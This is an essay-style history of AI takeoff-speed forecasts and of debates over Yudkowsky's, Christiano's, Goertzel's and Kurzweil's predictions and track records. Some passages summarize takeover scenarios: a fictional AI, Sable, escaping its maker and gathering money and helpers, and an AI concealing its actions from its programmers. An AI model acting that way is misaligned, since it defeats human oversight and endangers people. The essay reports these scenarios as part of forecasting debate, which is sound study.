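The institute's public connection with Kurzweil caused similar confusion. Weird Things (2009), a sceptical science blog, attacked Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis over their technological promises and the fees they charged for futurology, and cited the institute's Singularity Summit as an example. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, replied that many of the criticisms of the two men were perfectly valid, but that the blogger had missed some crucial points. Someone in Vassar's position could consistently accept those criticisms, because an argument against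 Kurzweil's curves doesn't apply to the self-improvement loop.

A missed date doesn't refute the claim about speed. Nobody had built a seed AI by the end of 2020, so nobody had seen how fast one would take off, and a takeoff in 2060 could still be fast even if someone had wrongly predicted it for 2010. Likewise, AI that arrived on schedule wouldn't show that it was about to improve itself overnight. A reader may reasonably trust a forecaster's other predictions less after a missed date. The miss counts more directly against the belief that building a seed AI was a small project.

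In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and Anna Salamon made separate arguments for two claims. The first was that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and the second was that, if it came, there was a good chance an intelligence explosion would follow. Someone can reject the first claim and accept the second. As a hypothetical example, a person who sees a 50% chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a 50% chance that an explosion would follow it, should see a 25% chance of both.

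### Real links between speed and date

When AI arrives and how fast it takes off are separate questions, but the answers can affect each other. A later takeoff can be faster if there is a hardware overhang, meaning that spare computing power is already available when AI first runs. LessWrong lists such overhangs among the conditions that Yudkowsky thought would favour a hard takeoff. But if AI is late because it needs enormous machines that nobody has built yet, there may be no spare hardware when it finally runs.

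Even so, a late takeoff can be fast without an overhang or any self-improvement. A commenter on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* imagined that training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴ operations, and that training the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. If the largest training runs grew fourfold every year from 2023, they would reach both levels in about 2037, ten months apart, even though progress would be completely smooth.

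According to the same post, gradual progress can also make superintelligence arrive sooner, because moderately good AI helps with the research. Suppose the remaining work would take people twenty years. If AI gives no help until the end, superintelligence arrives after twenty years. If AI doubles the pace of research every five years, they finish five years' worth of work in the first five years, ten in the next five, and the last five in fifteen months. Superintelligence then arrives after a little over eleven years, at the end of a longer and more gradual takeoff.

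### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made a related argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be an unprecedented upheaval, and it could run from its first large effects to annual doubling in five years. By Bostrom's 2014 definitions, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises, a takeoff of that length is moderate, a category that covers months or years, while a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

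The definition includes no date, but readers assumed one. The post about the term "slow takeoff" opens with its author admitting that he long took "slow" to mean later in calendar time. He partly blames Christiano, who happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later one. Another commenter remembered people who dismissed Yudkowsky's view as science fiction and thought Christiano's more sensible, although Christiano was describing something like the Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would take eighteen months if the original took 150 years.

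Christiano summed up his view by saying that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only relative to the date of superintelligence (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). If superintelligence arrives in 2040, for example, AI might transform the economy from 2030 in a gradual takeoff, while people might see little until 2040 in a sudden one. But people who expected a gradual takeoff usually expected superintelligence later as well. If they expected it in 2055, with large effects from 2045, they expected those effects later than someone who predicted a sudden takeoff in 2040.

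Yudkowsky also expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that an AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design was no longer the bottleneck for vaccines, and regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads. In 2002, More had made a milder version of this point, noting that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose in the mid-1990s. If they are right about the delay, AI could improve steadily for years and the takeoff would still count as fast by Christiano's definition, because economic growth would not have had time to speed up.

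Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. That seems very likely, but the gap could be ten years or two weeks. He expected years because companies would be trying hard to make AI useful and would make any easy improvement as soon as it was profitable. Yudkowsky replied that some inventions do almost nothing until they cross a threshold, as with aeroplanes that couldn't quite fly. Christiano was less certain of a slow takeoff than his reputation suggests, and gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

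### Progress from 2023 to 2026

So far, AI has developed much more as the gradualists expected. Several companies have improved their models release by release, none has gotten far ahead of the others, and their products have earned a lot of money while still well short of superintelligence. In 2001, Yudkowsky had ruled out this middle course between a hard takeoff and irrelevance.

They also don't match Kurzweil's picture very closely. He was right that growing computing power would matter enormously, and his date of 2029 looks far better than the singularitarians' early ones. But he expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, and told More it was conservative to think scientists would finish by 2029. Companies instead used text to train neural networks that only loosely resemble the brain. People use the results through screens and keyboards, and the merger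 hasn't begun in any sense he described.

By Christiano's measure, the question is still open, because a slow takeoff hasn't started. World output was growing by about 3% a year in 2025, far below 19%.

The recent record is limited evidence about a hard takeoff because people still direct AI research. Yudkowsky's argument for speed applies once an AI can do that research without them. According to measurements at Anthropic, AI had roughly doubled the pace of research there, but people still made the most important contributions. Gradual progress until AI can work without people is consistent with gradual progress afterward, but also with a sudden change. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a set of notes, describes the second case, in which one project suddenly pulls away after a gradual approach.

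As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose several years of useful, profitable AI before human-level AI had a 90% chance under the gradual view and a 30% chance under the sudden view. Seeing those years should triple the odds in favour of the gradual view. A reader who began at even odds would lower the probability of a sudden takeoff from 50% to 25%, a substantial change that still leaves the question open.

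Smooth progress can also feel sudden to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, transforms society. In reality, nobody has such a scale for measuring AI.

The best evidence about takeoff speed will come once AI can do the whole job of a leading research team, including choosing the problems. If the next generation of models still takes months and rival companies stay close behind, Kurzweil and Christiano will have been closer to right. If one company's system starts producing much better successors every few days, Yudkowsky will have been right about speed, though wrong about the date, and the world's economic statistics for that year may not yet show anything unusual.

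## Revisions and disavowals

By about 2006, Yudkowsky was telling visitors to his website to disregard nearly everything he had written about seed AI, though the cutoff date varied. In one notice he called everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". In another he told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he didn't share. In a third version he called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call".

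The two notices have cutoff dates a year apart, and only the first makes Yudkowsky's 2002 work obsolete. That work includes his January forecast of a Singularity between 2005 and 2020 and *Levels of Organization*, which he wrote later that year. He addressed the paper separately, writing that he no longer considered its theory useful for building an AI from scratch, though it was still a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

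A general notice tells people not to quote the old essays as his current views, but it doesn't specify which claims he thinks were wrong, or why. Anyone who concluded from it that he no longer expected a takeoff within hours would have been mistaken.

### The essays of 2008

In the autumn of 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of autobiographical essays about his early errors. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* collects twelve of them as an illustration of "the dynamics of irrational belief". He refers to his younger selves as Eliezer1997 or Eliezer2001, like versions of a program. The essays are recollections, and he warned that he could hardly bear to reread his old writing, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he wasn't sure of the order, or even the year, of some events.

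His original plan relied on the AI to work out what was good. He thought that if moral value was real, a superintelligence would probably discover it, and if it wasn't, a world in which the AI killed everyone was worth no less than any other. By 2001 he favoured a design that was known to be friendly, but only as a precaution, and he kept finding new justifications for the original plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described what changed his mind in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, published on 25 September 2008. He had been trying to write a science fiction story about a mindless physical effect that forces a particular outcome. Until then he had contrasted natural selection with intelligence. With a third example, he saw that all three steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. The outcomes need not be good. He reexamined his 1997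 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Five days later, Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated this realization to late 2002. He had once argued for going ahead without complete knowledge, partly because less careful rivals might otherwise build AI first. He had since decided not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. He admitted it was hard to say "I'm not ready to write code" in a field that respects people with programs or funding.

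The essays retract the plan to build the AI first and trust the result, but not the predicted dates or the speed of takeoff. The new caution depends on something like the old view of takeoff, because a mistake in an AI's goals is fatal only if nobody can correct it in time. He also didn't give up on the small team at that point, since his essay asking for brilliant programmers came more than two years after the realization.

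Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind and later co-founded DeepMind, pointed out in the comments that the change of plan affected the institute's schedule. He thought that making an AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on doing the safety work first would probably come second. Yudkowsky replied that these were not separate jobs, because "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Legg's point about time, since a project with an extra requirement will usually take longer than one without it. Yudkowsky gave no new date.

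### The speed he kept

Yudkowsky restated his forecast that December, in the debate with Hanson. He expected AI to improve quickly and in one place at some point in its development, and he defined "quickly" as "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". His December 2001 glossary had said hours or weeks "rather than months or decades". The later definition differs only in that it doesn't rule out months, so a three-month takeoff would fall between its two categories. He also still thought the AI would probably develop full-scale nanotechnology. He had disowned the texts in which he first made these claims, but the claims had hardly changed, except that he no longer gave a year.

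A commenter on the 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that if the AI first had to master AI theory, people might have years or decades of warning, since it would presumably show considerable ability before it could rewrite an AI textbook. Another commenter noted that a passage he had quoted about "six months" had since disappeared from the post.

By 2013 Yudkowsky was less certain about the theory, though not necessarily about the outcome, than he had been in his 1998 reply to Hanson. He titled the final chapter of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* "An Open Problem".

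A larger change came in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that taught itself without human games. Yudkowsky observed that in about two years, computers had gone from never having beaten a professional on even terms to playing far better than any human, only because people had improved and simplified the design. He concluded that a rise resembling a hard takeoff didn't need self-improvement. In September 2021 he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson. He admitted that the picture was wrong, but thought he had erred by being too cautious.

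His forecast no longer requires an AI to redesign itself before it surpasses people, so the objection that easy improvements will run out matters less. But the self-improvement loop was also his reason for expecting a takeoff in hours. Without it, the speed depends on how quickly people can design, train and test the next system, which took about two years for Go and takes months for a large language model. A single training run can still produce a sudden jump, as AlphaZero's did at chess in a few hours, but general ability is harder to train because it has no rulebook or final score.

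Yudkowsky still thought a takeoff could take only hours. In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, he agreed that an AI able to completely conceal its actions from its programmers would be preceded by one less able to do so, but suggested that the earlier AI might come only two hours before. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander summarized Yudkowsky's view as a takeoff lasting between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting, but not decades. A takeoff of a few years would not have counted as hard in 2001.

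He became much more reluctant to give dates. In his 2021 essay on biology-inspired forecasts, he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and said that his intuitions might be better than any probabilities he put on them. But he conceded that his behaviour implied an even chance of human-level AI well before 2050. In February 2024 he told the *Guardian* that the time remaining looked more like five years than fifty, and that it could be two years or ten. This is close to his 2002 estimate that the Singularity was most likely 6 to 13 years away, but by 2024 he no longer had a project of his own that was supposed to bring it about.

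### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. It is easy to predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, but hard to predict where each molecule will end up. In their view, the fatal outcome of building superintelligence with current methods is easy to predict, but the date and the path are hard to predict, and they don't name a year.

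They still think that AIs could improve AI and set off an intelligence explosion, but the book's argument doesn't depend on this happening within hours. In their illustrative story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it before it becomes superintelligent. It gathers money, computers and human helpers, but for a long time it holds back from making a much more intelligent successor because it doesn't yet know how to make one that shares its goals. A seed AI in Yudkowsky's early essays would not have held back, though Spike Jones suggested a similar obstacle to a hard takeoff in 2001, that an AI might oppose further growth.

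The book also slightly revises Yudkowsky's earlier claims about computing power. He and Soares propose that governments monitor or ban clusters of computer chips, which makes sense only if an AI needs such clusters. But they suggest setting the threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, because researchers might find much more efficient methods. A small company could afford eight chips. They therefore accept that AI has needed huge data centres so far, but not that it always will, so "a brain in a box in a basement" remains possible.

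Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends something close to the basement scenario, but thinks that most AI safety researchers now consider it somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already refuted. A commenter put the chance of one strict version at about 3%. In that version, a small team with fewer than 32 top chips achieves takeoff in under two weeks, before any larger group has built a powerful AI. The estimate is for all of these conditions holding together, so it doesn't cover an equally fast takeoff in a giant data centre.

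### Goertzel's changing dates

Goertzel had less to retract about takeoff speed, because he had generally expected something between a hard and a soft takeoff. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he complained that he had found no clear logical argument for the institute's position and had to construct one himself. His version was roughly that if someone builds an advanced AI without a provably friendly design, it will probably have a hard takeoff, and the result will probably be a superhuman AI whose values leave no place for people. Goertzel agreed that the argument made sense given its premises, but he didn't accept them. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but nobody could estimate its odds with much confidence.

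The argument's conclusion depends on two steps, each of which is said to be only probable. If a hard takeoff had a 60% chance and a bad outcome after it also had a 60% chance, the chance of disaster by this route would be only 36%. Goertzel mostly disputed the second step, because he doubted that a mind's values were as easy to get fatally wrong as the institute thought.

In January 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) started from a list of points on which the two seemed to agree. Muehlhauser's list included the claims that human-level AI was "likely this century" and that it would transform the world "after a slow or hard takeoff". This allowed almost ninety years for human-level AI to arrive and left the speed of takeoff open. Ten years earlier, the institute had expected its AI by 2020 at the latest.

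Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed more about how to reason. Muehlhauser recommended what he called Technical Rationality, which combines logic, probability theory and decision theory with what psychologists know about human bias. Goertzel objected that it had no practical track record, and that the theorems used to justify probability theory assume a mind with unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser answered that a finite mind can approximate the ideal. The dispute affects how much the old forecasts should count against Yudkowsky, who wrote that his training as a rationalist began when he recognized his early errors. If such training improves forecasting, his predictions from before it are weaker evidence of how reliable his current ones are.

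There is some evidence that training in probability and bias improves forecasting. In tournaments that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers began running in 2011, about an hour of it improved accuracy by roughly 10%. But the questions were about politics and economics, and most had answers within a year. Nobody has shown a similar benefit for predictions about technology decades away.

Goertzel's predicted date went from 2016 to between 2040 and 2060, and has since moved earlier again. At a conference in Panama in March 2024, he said it was quite plausible that human-level AI would arrive within three to eight years, between 2027 and 2032, and that a far superhuman AI could follow within a few years. He had moved the date by decades in each direction, but he still expected the takeoff to last years. In October 2025 he replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in an essay, "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI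 All Wrong", still arguing that a mind's values are not independent of its intelligence. He had told Muehlhauser in 2012 that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, even if a machine achieved it.

### The institute and the others

The Singularity Institute widened its range of dates but still expected a fast takeoff. Salamon (2011), who worked at the institute, wrote on a blog about the singularity hypothesis about what would follow if human effort was enough to produce AI "this century". She thought a large population of fast-thinking AIs might then improve themselves in a rapid cascade. She considered the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff comparatively small, "although non-negligible". Her wording is much more cautious than the 2001 forecasts, and "fairly rapid" could mean weeks or years.

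Yudkowsky also regretted the institute's name. By his 2011 debate with Hanson, so many people associated "singularity" with Kurzweil's curves that he joked it should have been called the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". In the same debate, Hanson said there was a chance that Yudkowsky was right about a small project overtaking the world, and that somebody ought to be working on it. This wasn't a change of mind, since he thought the chance was small, but it narrows the dispute to how likely a local takeoff is.

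Legg gave an early date and kept to it. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. He repeated the 2028 figure in 2023. Giving three probabilities instead of one range made his forecast much easier to assess later. He was noncommittal about the speed of takeoff. He expected human engineers to make the first human-level AI more intelligent before it improved itself, and thought the improvement after that might be very fast or might prove impossible. Kurzweil also kept his dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

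### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

In 2008 a commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* asked Yudkowsky how much his "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking. Garfinkel took up the question in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. By then Yudkowsky was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel also took the risk seriously, but argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other intelligent person who had thought about the risk for a long time.

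He considered two of his examples fairly clear-cut: the nanotechnology forecast and the institute's early date for its AI. He called three others more disputable:

- Yudkowsky was very confident in 2008 that AI would advance suddenly, in one place and with little computing power.
- In the early 2010s he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%, on the basis of arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps.
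- He relied on "coherence arguments", which use the mathematics of rational choice to predict how advanced AIs will behave, and which several critics later rejected.

Garfinkel considered the nanotechnology case especially important because it resembled Yudkowsky's later position. Both times, Yudkowsky held an unusual and confident belief that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would give a more positive impression. He hadn't read some of the longer texts completely, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. The selection is a serious limitation, because the examples show that Yudkowsky made some large errors but not how often he made them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes twenty predictions at 80% confidence will get about four wrong, and a list of only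 those four would look the same as one for someone who got four out of five wrong.

Some readers thought it unfair to use the oldest examples. Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time, and one defender compared citing them to digging up somebody's school essays on communism. Garfinkel, who had mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice, replied that this was not a casual opinion, because Yudkowsky had thought about the subject for a long time and founded an organization because of it. He also pointed out that forecasts about distant technology take decades to test, so the clearest tests are bound to be old. That is a good reason to include the old examples but not to give them full weight, because people can learn a lot in twenty years.

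Commenters next disputed whether Yudkowsky had learned from his failed forecasts. His defenders said that he had repeatedly disowned his early writing. A commenter answered that disowning an opinion doesn't remove the failed prediction from someone's record. Garfinkel added that Yudkowsky's essays about his past mostly explain why he took so long to worry about AI with the wrong goals, and don't discuss why his forecasts failed. This is true of *My Naturalistic Awakening* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.

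Yudkowsky's 2021 essay on biology-inspired forecasts gave his defenders a better example. It mentions "a certain teenaged futurist", his younger self, who in 1999 forecast a seed AI in 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky says that Muehlhauser read a draft and thought he ought to acknowledge the episode. He was reluctant, because he dislikes people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better, but he wrote that the young man had been "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed". He argued that a wide range around the same date would only have hidden the bad reasoning behind it. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he had recommended saying "Oops" after a mistake and admitting that one had not been even a little right. The 2021 passage comes close to doing so, though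 readers have to recognize the futurist as Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky also offered the excuse that almost nobody in 1999 was putting probability distributions on forecasts. One critic objected that Hanson had been writing about betting on scientific questions since 1990. Yudkowsky's own plan from 2000 is a better counterexample, since it gave a 95% range and a midpoint for the arrival of nanotechnology.

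The 95% range on Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast also weakens the defence that his forecasts were vaguer than Garfinkel made them sound. That defence is reasonable for the AI forecast, which the institute had hedged and spread over fifteen years, and which one defender thought read more like a 70% range than a 90% one. If an overconfident forecaster misses half the time, whatever confidence he claims, and a calibrated one misses a 70% range 30% of the time, then the AI miss raises the odds that Yudkowsky was overconfident by a factor of only 50/30, or about 1.7. A calibrated forecaster misses a 95% range only 5% of the time, so the failed nanotechnology forecast raises the odds by a factor of 10. That failure is the strongest single item in Garfinkel's case, although it is mostly evidence about Yudkowsky as he was in 2000.

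The later examples can't be settled in the same way, because Yudkowsky and many of his defenders still hold the views that Garfinkel criticized. As one defender said, nobody can fairly demand that Yudkowsky admit to an error he doesn't think he made. The same defender first claimed that Christiano thought Hanson's side of the 2008 debate had aged especially badly, but then corrected himself, saying Christiano thought Hanson had done better than Yudkowsky on how sudden and how competitive AI development would be.

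Garfinkel and his critic also disagreed about how fast a takeoff the old arguments for AI risk required. Garfinkel called an extremely sudden takeoff their central premise. His critic replied that it made little difference whether AI took a week or a year to pass human ability, and counted anything from one week to ten years as fast enough. A slower takeoff may well still be dangerous, since people could fail to control an AI that took five years to surpass them. But by accepting so wide a range, the critic gave up what was distinctive about the 2001 forecast, because Yudkowsky then called the longer part of that range a soft takeoff.

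Garfinkel later added reflections to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, saying that in a second version he would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. A list of Yudkowsky's errors doesn't by itself settle how much to defer to him, because that depends on how other forecasters did over the same period, and nobody had compiled their mistakes as carefully.
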